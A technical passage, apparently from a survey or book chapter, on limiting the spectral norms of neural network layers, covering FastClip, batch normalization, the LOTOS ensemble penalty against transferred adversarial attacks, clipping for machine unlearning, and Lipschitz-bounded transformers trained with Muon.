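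With λ = 1/3, Clip reaches the target in one step and produces the same kernel that repeated clipping and cutting converges to. This is the closest three-entry kernel with a norm of at most 3. It isn't clipping in the strict sense, because the two singular values of 2 fall to 1.667 and the zero rises to 0.333. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say their method can clip exactly for convolutions with various kinds of padding and stride. That claim can hold for the norm, which reaches the target here, but not for the other singular values.

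The result is also close to rescaling here because a single kernel with three weights leaves little room for a more selective change. The difference grows with more channels. Suppose the layer also doubles a second channel, without mixing the two. The most stretched signal lies entirely in the first channel, so g is zero for every weight of the second. Clip therefore leaves that channel's four singular values at 2, while rescaling lowers them to 1.5. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 kernels, and changing them in combination can affect some directions far more than others.

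Sharing weights can also reduce the number of passes needed. On a signal of length 32, the circular (1, 2, 1) layer has 11 singular values above 3. They correspond to slow waves, which a short kernel affects in similar ways, so the same step of 1/3 brings all 11 to 3 or below. A dense layer with the same matrix would need 11 passes.

The procedure is the same for zero padding, where the Fourier method isn't exact. On the signal of length 4, the zero-padded layer has g = (0.809, 1, 0.809) and ‖g‖² = 2.309, so the right step is 0.433.

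| Zero-padded (1, 2, 1), target 3 | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.618, 2.618, 1.382, 0.382 |
| Exact clipping | 3, 2.618, 1.382, 0.382 |
| Clip, λ = 0.433 | 3, 2.217, 1.248, 0.465 |
| Rescaling | 3, 2.171, 1.146, 0.317 |

PowerQR and Clip also work on a convolution combined with the batch normalization after it, though Clip then changes only the convolution's weights. If batch normalization multiplies the relevant channels by 10, the gradient g is 10 times as long, and the right step is 100 times smaller. Consistent with this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had to use a much smaller λ for such pairs, which made the pairs' norms approach the target more slowly.

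### FastClip

Running Clip to convergence after every training update would be slow. FastClip spreads the work over the whole of training:

```
run 10 rounds of PowerQR from a random vector
for every training update:
    update the weights as usual
    run 1 round of PowerQR from the last v₁
    after every 100th update:
        take one Clip step
        run 10 rounds of PowerQR from a new random vector
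```

One round per update is enough because, as in Yoshida and Miyato's method, the weights change little between updates. The ten initial rounds give the method a good first estimate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used these settings without tuning in all their experiments, except for the versions that also control batch normalization. The method works with any optimizer.

FastClip adds little computation. In 100 updates, it runs 110 rounds of PowerQR and one Clip step, each with a single input vector. With a common batch size of 128, training passes 12,800 images through the layer in the same period, so the overhead is about 1 percent of the arithmetic. It can be a larger share of the running time, because a graphics processor handles single inputs less efficiently than large batches.

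These shortcuts make the limit on the norm approximate. The norm can grow during the 100 updates between Clip steps. A single Clip step lowers the norm only part of the way to the target if λ is too small, and in a dense layer it doesn't change any other singular values above the target. The estimate of v₁ is also inexact. For example, in a dense layer that stretches one direction by 4 and a perpendicular one by 2, a step toward c = 3 leaves a norm of about 3.03 if the estimate contains one part of the second direction to ten parts of the first.

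*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* therefore calls a layer clipped to C if its norm is approximately C. The thesis leaves the three algorithms unchanged and uses FastClip to train ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify together. An approximate limit is enough for a regularizer, but a certificate needs guaranteed upper bounds on the norms, computed after training.

### Which spectra a convolution can have

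Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against the method of Sedghi and colleagues, which clips the whole spectrum at once. They argue that convolutions can't have arbitrary spectra, so a method that first chooses new singular values and then looks for a convolution that has them can't be correct.

Their theorem gives a formula for circular convolutions with a single input or output channel. For one channel on each side and a kernel f₀, …, f_{k−1}, the singular values are

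√( c₀ + 2c₁ cos θ + 2c₂ cos 2θ + … + 2c_{k−1} cos (k−1)θ ),

where θ runs through the multiples of 2π/n and cᵢ is the sum of all products of two kernel weights that are i positions apart. For (1, 2, 1), c₀ = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, c₁ = 2 + 2 = 4 and c₂ = 1. At θ = 0, the formula gives √(6 + 8 + 2) = 4, the spectral norm found earlier. With several channels on one side, the squared singular values of the separate kernels add up at each θ. The formula is the squared size of the kernel's Fourier transform, written out, so it also follows from Sedghi and colleagues' theorem.

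A corollary gives easily computed bounds on σ₁. With one channel, σ₁ lies between the sum of the weights and the sum of their absolute values. If no weight is negative, the two sums are equal, so σ₁ is that sum.

The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so the singular values come in equal pairs, except at θ = 0 and, for even n, at a half turn. For one-dimensional signals, this leaves at most two unpaired values. An image has a vertical and a horizontal frequency, and each can be zero or a half turn, so up to four values can be unpaired. For example, a 2 × 2 kernel with rows (4, 2) and (1, 0), applied to a 2 × 2 image with circular padding, has the four unpaired singular values 7, 5, 3 and 1.

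Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say they are the first to reveal that circular convolutions can't have arbitrary spectra. Their summary of the work adds that earlier researchers overlooked this limitation, and that the oversight led to unexpected behavior. But the pairing of singular values was already known in 2018, when Sedghi and colleagues wrote that, except in rare cases, only about half of a circular layer's singular values are distinct, for any number of input and output channels.

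The pairing doesn't interfere with clipping either, because clipping two equal singular values either lowers both to the target or leaves both unchanged. The obstacle is that the clipped layer may need a larger kernel, which Sedghi and colleagues dealt with by cutting the kernel down.

The formula shows why a small kernel usually can't have a clipped spectrum. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the squared singular values of a three-entry kernel are a quadratic polynomial in cos θ. Unless it is constant, this polynomial takes any given value for at most two values of cos θ. On a signal of length 32, exact clipping of (1, 2, 1) at c = 3 sets 11 singular values to 3, at six different values of cos θ, so no three-entry kernel can have that spectrum. A kernel with k entries can have singular values equal to c at no more than k − 1 values of cos θ, unless all its singular values are equal.

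Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues introduce the limitation with an example that is also about kernel size. A 1 × 1 kernel with one channel multiplies the whole image by a single number, so all its singular values are equal, whatever the weight. A larger kernel would remove that restriction. Clipping the 1 × 1 layer is always exact because all its singular values fall to the target together.

Kernel size also limits Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' own method for setting a whole spectrum. They use PowerQR to find all the singular values and directions, construct a linear map with the desired values, and fit a kernel to that map's outputs on random inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best fit for the circular example is (0.75, 1.75, 0.75), the exactly clipped kernel without its fourth entry. This is the same kernel that clipping and cutting produced, with a norm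 of 3.25. Unlike the Fourier method, the fit works for any padding, but they consider it impractical for large networks because it must store all the singular directions. For the layer in their timing test, that would be a matrix with more than a billion entries.

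## Clipped networks under test, 2024 and 2025

FastClip keeps each layer's spectral norm near a chosen target during training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether this makes networks more accurate and harder to attack, and compared it with four older methods. The results depend strongly on batch normalization, which can undo most of the limit on the spectral norm. Members of the same group later found that clipping makes attacks transfer more easily between networks. They also used clipped networks to study how to remove the influence of chosen training data.

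### Two networks and two attacks

The tests used two networks, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a target norm of 1 for every convolution and dense layer. One was the ResNet-18 with halved sums, (x + φ(x))/2. The other was Deep Layer Aggregation (DLA), a larger network that merges the outputs of earlier and later layers. DLA also adds layer outputs, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not halve these sums, so its Lipschitz constant can be well above 1 even if every layer reaches the target.

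They measured attack accuracy with two attacks that use the network's own gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the image by a small step that raises the network's error, then moves it back to the nearest allowed point if it is too far from the original. It ran for 50 steps, with the total change limited by a budget ε of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. If ε applies to each pixel value separately, as is usual for this attack, 0.02 is a change of about 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Many other tests allow a change of 8 on that scale for CIFAR-10 and an ε of 0.3 for MNIST, so these budgets are fairly small.

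The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max(lead, 0),

where the lead is the correct class's score minus the highest other score after the change. A larger c makes longer changes worthwhile. The tests used c = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and c = 0.1 on MNIST.

With a fixed c, the attack's outcome depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose that the lead starts at m and falls by g per unit of distance. The best change then has length cg/2 and lowers the lead by cg²/2, so the attack succeeds only if m is at most cg²/2. Dividing all the scores by 10 doesn't move the nearest misclassified image, but it divides m by 10 and g² by 100, so the attack fails on some images where it would have succeeded before. Carlini and Wagner's original version avoids this by searching for a suitable c. Clipping tends to shrink the scores, so part of a clipped network's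 Carlini–Wagner accuracy may come from the smaller scale alone.

### Norms close to the target

Before comparing accuracies, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues checked whether each method reached its target norm. They trained a network with one convolution and one dense layer on MNIST and computed the convolution's true norm after every pass through the data. They tested four versions of the convolution with different kernel sizes, strides and padding, including reflection padding and replicate padding (which repeats the edge value). Only FastClip brought the norm to 1 in all four. It also kept the layer norms closest to 1 in ResNet-18 and DLA. FastClip took less time per pass than the Fourier-based methods of Senderovich and colleagues and of Delattre and colleagues, which were more accurate than the other rivals.

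They also measured how far the circular norm is from the true norm for random kernels with other kinds of padding, and found that the error grows sharply with the number of channels. But they report the absolute error, and the norm of a random layer also grows with the number of channels, so the relative error may grow much less.

### Accuracy with and without batch normalization

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. For the right half, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed all the batch normalization layers.

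| Method | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Clean, no batch norm. | PGD, no batch norm. | Carlini–Wagner, no batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 | not given | not given | not given |
| Miyato and colleagues | 94.82 | 23.48 | 16.68 | 88.83 | 35.18 | 48.48 |
| Gouk and colleagues | 89.98 | 16.13 | 18.79 | 19.80 | 14.66 | 12.63 |
| Senderovich and colleagues | 94.19 | 21.74 | 20.53 | 68.29 | 39.84 | 43.82 |
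| Delattre and colleagues | 93.17 | 21.08 | 24.05 | 39.35 | 16.22 | 11.92 |
| FastClip | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |

With batch normalization, FastClip scored best on every measure but improved only modestly on the unclipped network, by half a point in clean accuracy, 2 points against PGD and 10 against Carlini–Wagner. Removing batch normalization lowered FastClip's clean accuracy by 3 points but brought much larger gains under attack.

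On MNIST, FastClip raised accuracy under PGD attack from 15.30 to 47.90 percent with batch normalization, and reached 78.50 percent without it. Clean accuracy stayed above 99 percent throughout. Without batch normalization, the network trained with Delattre and colleagues' method did slightly better than FastClip under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 96.93 percent accuracy compared to 95.35 percent.

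The older methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. Gouk and colleagues' rescaling shrinks every direction, not only those the layer stretches most. If the inner layers of a block output almost nothing, the block returns roughly x/2, and eight such blocks reduce the signal to 1/256. Batch normalization restores the scale after each convolution, so the method still works with it. FastClip keeps most of the smaller singular values closer to their original values.

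Miyato and colleagues' method also rescales, yet it reached 88.83 percent, probably because it imposes a looser limit. Its reshaped norm can leave a 3 × 3 layer with a true norm of up to 3, so a halved block with two such layers has a bound of up to (1 + 3 × 3)/2 = 5, not 1. The five methods therefore had the same nominal target but did not limit the networks equally. The comparison also does not show how each method would do at its own best target.

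DLA could not learn at all without batch normalization, whichever clipping method they used. With it, the method of Miyato and colleagues did slightly better than FastClip under both attacks on CIFAR-10:

| DLA on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 94.82% | 21.67% | 11.19% |
| Miyato and colleagues | 95.06% | 23.62% | 17.75% |
| FastClip | 95.53% | 22.54% | 17.14% |

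Under attack, the two methods differ by no more than the reported uncertainty of about one point. On MNIST, FastClip had the best DLA results in all three columns, though PGD still cut its accuracy to 16.74 percent.

### How batch normalization restores the scale

A clipped convolution produces smaller outputs, which have a smaller standard deviation. Batch normalization divides the outputs by this standard deviation, which restores much of the magnification that clipping removed.

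The circular (1, 2, 1) layer on a signal of length 4 shows the effect. If the input values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the output is the average of the convolution's squared singular values. Batch normalization with a learned scale γ of 1 then divides the output by the square root of that average.

| Convolution | Singular values | Batch normalization's factor | Norm of the two together |
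|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| Rescaled to 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Clipped to 2 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Clipped to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Rescaling the convolution doesn't change the combined norm of the convolution and batch normalization, because batch normalization cancels the scaling, except for the effect of the small constant ε in its formula. Clipping lowers the combined norm a little by making the singular values more equal. Once all the nonzero values are the same, lowering the clipping target has no further effect.

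Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network on MNIST. As they lowered the convolution's target norm, the norm of the batch normalization layer rose, and their combined norm fell only slightly. In the clipped ResNet-18, some convolutions had norm 1, but composing them with the following batch normalization layer gave a much larger norm. The network was therefore not 1-Lipschitz, which explains why clipping improved its accuracy under attack so little.

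### Limiting batch normalization separately or jointly

Removing batch normalization is not a general solution, because DLA needs it. Gouk and colleagues had already proposed limiting it instead, by lowering the learned scale γ in any channel whose scaling factor is too large. If the convolution and the batch normalization each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the pair. But batch normalization then can't amplify any channel, even one where the convolution's output is very small.

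The alternative is to clip a convolution and the batch normalization after it as one linear map. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did this in addition to clipping the convolution itself. They left the batch normalization layer itself unconstrained, took smaller steps and clipped every 500 updates. The table compares the versions of FastClip on CIFAR-10.

| Network and treatment of batch normalization | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
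|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no limit | 95.28% | 24.48% | 24.31% |
| ResNet-18, separate limit | 90.59% | 25.97% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-18, joint limit | 94.63% | 25.02% | 33.77% |
| ResNet-18, removed | 92.08% | 41.37% | 56.28% |
| DLA, no limit | 95.53% | 22.54% | 17.14% |
| DLA, separate limit | 89.27% | 23.40% | 39.16% |
| DLA, joint limit | 95.02% | 25.93% | 28.16% |

The joint limit kept clean accuracy within about half a point of the version without a limit, whereas the separate limit lowered it by 5 to 6 points. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the separate limit did better than the joint limit, by 8 points on ResNet-18 and 11 on DLA. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write that the separate limit does not significantly improve robustness, which fits the PGD results but not the Carlini–Wagner results. For ResNet-18, removing batch normalization did better than the separate limit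 in all three columns.

With the separate limit in place, the older methods lost much more clean accuracy than FastClip. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell to 27.33 percent with Gouk and colleagues' method and to 85.91 percent with Miyato and colleagues' method. Miyato and colleagues' method again had the highest accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 49.94 percent on ResNet-18 and 40.64 percent on DLA, but it was less accurate than FastClip against PGD.

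The joint limit had not fully taken effect when training ended. In the three layers that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plot, the combined norms were still approaching 1, while some batch normalization layers had norms up to ten times the target. A product bound for such a network has to use the layers' actual norms rather than the target.

### Certificates and a missing control

None of these experiments measured certified accuracy, so a stronger attack might lower all the figures. The ResNet-18 without batch normalization was the best candidate for a certificate. Even if every layer's norm were 1.05 instead of 1, its product bound would still be below 2, not counting any rescaling of the input images. Guaranteed upper bounds on about twenty layer norms would have been enough to compute the certified radii.

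The PGD results are also weak evidence of robustness at the radii used for certificates, because the PGD tests limit the change to each value in an image, while certificates limit the Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.11, about eight times the usual certified radius of 0.141.

The largest gains came from clipped networks without batch normalization, but the comparison lacks an unclipped network without batch normalization. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite earlier findings that batch normalization makes networks easier to attack. Removing it may therefore account for part of the rise in PGD accuracy from 22.15 to 41.37 percent, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of clipping.

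A later project partly answered this question by attacking ResNet-18 networks without batch normalization, using images altered to fool other networks. An unclipped network classified 16.1 percent of these images correctly, compared with 26.2 percent for one clipped to 1. Clipping therefore improved accuracy on its own, at least against attacks of this kind.

### Attacks that transfer

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can train another network and alter images to fool it, and those images may also fool the target. Ensembles are a common defense, because an image that fools one member may not fool the others. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) studied how clipping affects this defense.

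They define the transfer rate from one network to another as the share of images altered to fool the first network that also fool the second. They count only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack and for which the attack on the first network succeeds. If 1,000 images meet these conditions and 700 of the altered versions fool the second network, the rate is 70 percent.

In ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, a lower clipping target made each network harder to attack but raised the transfer rate between them. This happened with and without batch normalization. As an explanation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues offer an inequality. If the loss of each network has Lipschitz constant at most L, a change of length ε moves each loss by at most Lε. Hence

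difference in average loss on attacked images ≤ difference on clean images + 2Lε.

A smaller L forces the two networks to respond more alike. But the inequality also holds when the attack fails on both, so it does not prove that more attacks transfer. Part of the increase may come from how the rate is defined. When clipping makes a network harder to fool, the attacks that still succeed probably involve images that were already close to being misclassified, and other networks are likely to find them difficult too.

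### The LOTOS penalty

LOTOS, which stands for "layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles", adds a penalty that makes corresponding layers of different networks sensitive to different input directions. Let A and B be the matrices of two such layers, and let v_A and v_B be the unit input vectors that they stretch most. In its simplest form, the penalty for the pair is

max(‖A v_B‖ − t, 0) + max(‖B v_A‖ − t, 0).

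The penalty is zero if neither layer stretches the other's most sensitive direction by more than t. The training loss is the usual loss plus this penalty, averaged over layers and pairs of networks and multiplied by a weight. The general version uses the k most sensitive directions of each layer.

With circular padding, the kernels (1, 2, 1)/4 and (−1, 2, −1)/4 meet the strictest condition, t = 0. On a signal of length 4, both have the singular values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first leaves a constant signal unchanged and maps the alternating signal to zero, while the second does the opposite, so the input change that most affects one layer's output has no effect on the other's. In practice, very small values of t reduced the accuracy of the individual networks, so Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used t = 0.8.

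The penalty needs little extra computation, because FastClip already tracks the most stretched direction of every layer. In an ensemble of N networks, each layer only has to process the N − 1 vectors from its counterparts. For three ResNet-18 networks, the time per pass through the data rose from 74.9 seconds with clipping to 79.3 with the penalty. Unclipped training took only 33.2 seconds, so clipping added much more time than its small amount of arithmetic would suggest.

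### Why one direction per layer may be enough

In a convolution with a short kernel, controlling one of the layer's thousands of singular directions also affects nearby ones, because the layer stretches waves of similar frequency by similar amounts. If layer A suppresses the wave that layer B stretches most, it also suppresses the neighboring waves.

The *LOTOS* paper turns this into a theorem for circular convolutions with one input and one output channel. If ‖A v₁‖ ≤ ε for B's most stretched direction v₁, then B's p-th direction satisfies

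‖A v_p‖ ≤ √( ε² + π ‖f‖² T² p/n ),

where f is the kernel, T its length and n the length of the signal. For the kernels in the example and n = 1,024, with ε = 0, the limit for the tenth direction is 0.32. The true value is about 0.0002. Since A has norm 1, the limit says nothing new beyond the 96th direction.

The proof assumes that the waves B stretches most are neighbors in frequency, which is not always true. The kernel (1, 0, 1)/2 stretches both the constant and the alternating signal by 1, more than any other wave. If A is (−1, 2, −1)/4 and v₁ is the constant signal, then A v₁ is zero, but A preserves the alternating signal's length. For n = 1,024, the theorem would limit that length to less than 0.2. The theorem therefore needs another condition on B.

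The experiments still support using a single direction. Raising k from 1 to 15 lowered the transfer rate by less than one percentage point, and training deteriorated once k reached 20. Replacing the singular vectors with random ones left the rate close to that of plain clipping, so the choice of direction matters. Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked nearly as well as applying it to all convolutions. The penalty can therefore also be used for ensembles of different architectures, since their first layers all receive the same images.

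### Ensembles against transferred attacks

For the main tests, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made the altered images with separately trained networks, half unclipped and half clipped to 1. They count only the images that an ensemble classified correctly before the attack, and report the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The results on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization were as follows.

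| ResNet-18 training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | not applicable | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Adding more clipped networks hardly helped, but a larger ensemble was worthwhile with the penalty. The averages don't show how much the results depend on the attacker's network, so the next table splits the results for three networks by the network used to make the attack.

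| Attacker's network | Unclipped ensemble | Clipped to 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped to 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |

Clipping doubled the ensemble's accuracy when the attacker used an unclipped network. Nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the attacker's network was clipped to 1, and attacks from a network clipped to 0.8 harmed the clipped ensemble more than the unclipped one. LOTOS kept an advantage in every case, but its accuracy against clipped attackers was only 18 to 27 percent.

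The penalty contributes less when the networks keep their batch normalization. For three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 30.3 percent without clipping, 35.2 percent with clipping and 36.3 percent with LOTOS. Most of the 6-point gain therefore comes from clipping, and the 1.1 points that LOTOS adds are about as large as the reported uncertainty. Clean accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.6 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 15.2, 18.9 and 20.2 percent, in the same order.

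LOTOS can also be combined with other defenses. Together with TRS, an earlier method that makes the gradients of an ensemble's members less similar, it raised accuracy under attack from 30.8 to 41.5 percent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same combination lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Adversarial training was far more effective than either method, reaching 60.1 percent on its own and only 61.7 percent with LOTOS added.

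### Clipping and machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent. The standard for comparison is a network retrained from scratch without those examples, but retraining usually takes too much computation. *AMUN* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* combines it with clipping. For each image to be forgotten, the method finds an altered copy that the network misclassifies and that is as close to the original as possible. It then briefly trains the network on that copy, using the wrong label the network gave it. This lowers the network's confidence on the original image to about the level it has for unseen images.

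A theorem in *AMUN* links the result to the Lipschitz constant. Let θ be the network's weights before unlearning, θ′ the weights after one training step, and θ* those of the retrained network. Then

‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C),

where δ is the distance between the image and its altered copy, β measures how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and C combines several losses on the two images. A smaller L lowers the bound if everything else stays the same. The theorem assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, which is not true of deep networks.

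Everything else is also unlikely to stay the same, because a lower Lipschitz constant pushes misclassified images further from the original. If the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and the original image's top score leads by m, the certificate from Lipschitz bounds gives δ ≥ m/(√2 L) for the distance δ to any misclassified image. The product Lδ therefore cannot fall below m/√2, however small L is. *AMUN* reports that more than 97 percent of the altered copies were further from their originals in clipped networks, though the caption of its plot implies the reverse.

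The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured success with a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in the training data. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random nonmember, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for forgetting a random tenth of the training images.

| Measurement | Unclipped | Clipped |
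|---|---|---|
| Attack score, training images against unseen ones, retrained network | 64.17% | 54.08% |
| Attack score, forgotten images against unseen ones, after AMUN without the other training images | 52.24% | 49.55% |
| The same, after AMUN with the other training images | 50.18% | 49.12% |
| Clean accuracy, retrained network | 94.33% | 89.01% |
| Clean accuracy, after AMUN without the other training images | 91.67% | 87.55% |

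Clipping brought the score closer to 50 percent only when the method had no access to the rest of the training data. With access, the unclipped network was already at chance. Clipping may help because, as the first row shows, a clipped network reveals much less about which images it was trained on even before any unlearning, so there is less to remove. *AMUN* attributes this to the regularizing effect of clipping, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. The retrained clipped network was 5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

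Forgetting half of the training images gave a similar result. After unlearning without using the other images, the attack score was 52.60 percent for the unclipped network and 49.64 percent for the clipped one. *AMUN* also tested adversarial training as a way to obtain robust networks, but adversarial training did worse than clipping on this task. For forgetting a tenth of the images, the network retrained with adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 81.72 percent, and the attack score after unlearning without the other images was 54.61 percent.

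## Bounded transformers and billion-parameter classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Most large models are transformers, and most of a transformer's weights are in dense layers. Software stores the matrices of these layers directly, so limiting their singular values is easier than limiting those of a convolution. Self-attention, which lets different parts of the input influence one another, is the obstacle because it has no Lipschitz constant. In 2025, researchers trained transformers with a guaranteed bound. A small one performed well with a low bound, but a larger one matched the accuracy of an ordinary transformer only with an astronomically high bound. In 2026, an image classifier without attention reached two billion weights with a bound of 1.

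### Why self-attention has no Lipschitz constant

A language transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. A self-attention layer uses three dense layers to compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. Its output for a token is a weighted average of all the values. To compute the weights, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. It then applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

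Since queries and keys both come from the input, the scores contain products of the input with itself. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and each is its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the three, 0. A small increase in the first token shifts weight from −t to t, and the output rises (2t² + 1)/3 times as much. This slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single number limits it for all t. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) credits the general result to Kim and colleagues (2021) and restricts it to unbounded inputs. Limiting the size of the inputs also limits the slope.

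As one remedy, Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the attention scores with the negative squared distance between query and key. According to Luo and colleagues, the resulting bound does not depend on the magnitude of the input, but it still depends on the number of tokens.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the dot product and limited the size of the vectors instead. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by √d. They also divide the scores by d instead of √d. A score is then an average of products of entries and can't exceed the product of the two vectors' RMS norms. With this change, attention has the bound

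max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS norms of any query, key and value. The bound applies to the sum of the changes in queries, keys and values. A change in the layer's input can affect all three, so Newhouse and colleagues also divide the output by 3.

The rest of the network has to keep these vectors small. Newhouse and colleagues cap the RMS norm of every token's initial vector at 1. They replace the residual sum x + φ(x) with the weighted average (1 − 1/N)x + φ(x)/N, where N is the number of residual connections, and divide the GELU activation by its largest slope, 1.1289. They also remove layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by its standard deviation and so can magnify changes without limit as that deviation approaches zero. The norms of the weight matrices then bound the size of every later vector, which bounds how much the attention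 layers can magnify changes.

### Capping all singular values at once

Newhouse and colleagues limit the singular values of the weight matrices using polynomials with only odd powers. If W has singular values σᵢ, then WWᵀW has singular values σᵢ³ and the same singular vectors. An odd polynomial of W therefore changes all the singular values at once, using only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. The correction in Parseval networks was already an odd polynomial, but it also pushed small singular values up to 1.

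Their "soft cap" applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to the singular values. For small x the two steps nearly cancel, leaving about x − 3α²x⁵, so large values shrink far more than small ones. With α = 0.01, a dense layer with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0 ends up with 3.74, 1.99, 1.99 and 0.

The "hard cap" approximates exact clipping. It uses the identity

min(σ, c) = ½ (c + σ − |c − σ|)

and computes the absolute value with a matrix version of the sign function, which odd polynomials can also approximate. The approximation error stays the same size throughout training, whereas the updates shrink as the learning rate falls to zero, so the errors can build up toward the end.

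Their third method, the "spectral hammer", finds only the largest singular value and sets it to c by adding (c − σ₁)u₁v₁ᵀ to the matrix. For a dense layer whose norm is above c, this makes the same change as one step of Clip, the 2024 algorithm of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues. The method doesn't reduce any other singular value above c until that value becomes the largest.

The caps are hard to apply to convolutions. For a circular convolution with a kernel of length k, MMᵀM is also a convolution, but its kernel has length 3k − 2. Truncating that kernel to length k would change the singular values again, as it did for Sedghi and colleagues.

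### Why the optimizer matters

A cap holds only if it removes at least as much as the preceding training update added. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, makes that amount predictable. It replaces the averaged gradient UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, so that all the singular values of the update equal 1, and then multiplies by the learning rate η. An update can therefore raise the norm of W by at most η. With weight decay of strength λ,

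‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − λη) ‖W‖ + η.

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right side is also at most 1/λ. Ordinary weight decay thus strictly limits the norm to 1/λ, which is 10 for λ = 0.1.

The same reasoning determines α, the strength of the soft cap. Suppose the limit is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no weight decay. No singular value can exceed 1.1 after an update, and α = 0.159 brings 1.1 back to 1. A singular value of 0.5 falls only to 0.498. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable α always exists and find the smallest one by solving an equation of degree four. The proof assumes that Muon's approximation of UVᵀ has no singular values above 1. Their largest models used a version whose singular values can reach 1.145, so they allowed for larger updates when choosing α.

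AdamW, the more common optimizer, scales the update of each weight separately, which only loosely limits the spectral norm of the whole update. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 update whose entries are all 1 or −1 can have a spectral norm anywhere from about 32 to 1,000. Newhouse and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for AdamW. They found that the spectral hammer worked best with AdamW, since its updates tend to concentrate in a few directions. However, one update can still raise several singular values.

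A provable limit may still be too high to be useful. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the layers' weight-decay limits to bound the whole network. With λ = 0.1 and ten layers, that bound is about 10 billion.

Newhouse and colleagues compared the methods by training about 1,600 dense networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. For a given Lipschitz bound, weight decay and rescaling both achieved a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. Among the methods tested with Muon on CIFAR-10, only rescaling and the two caps came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy. Rescaling did about as well as the caps, so preserving the smaller singular values mattered less here than in the ResNet-18 tests without batch normalization.

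### Two image classifiers with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two of their dense CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45 percent accuracy on unaltered images. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a product bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly as the attack's Euclidean budget grew.

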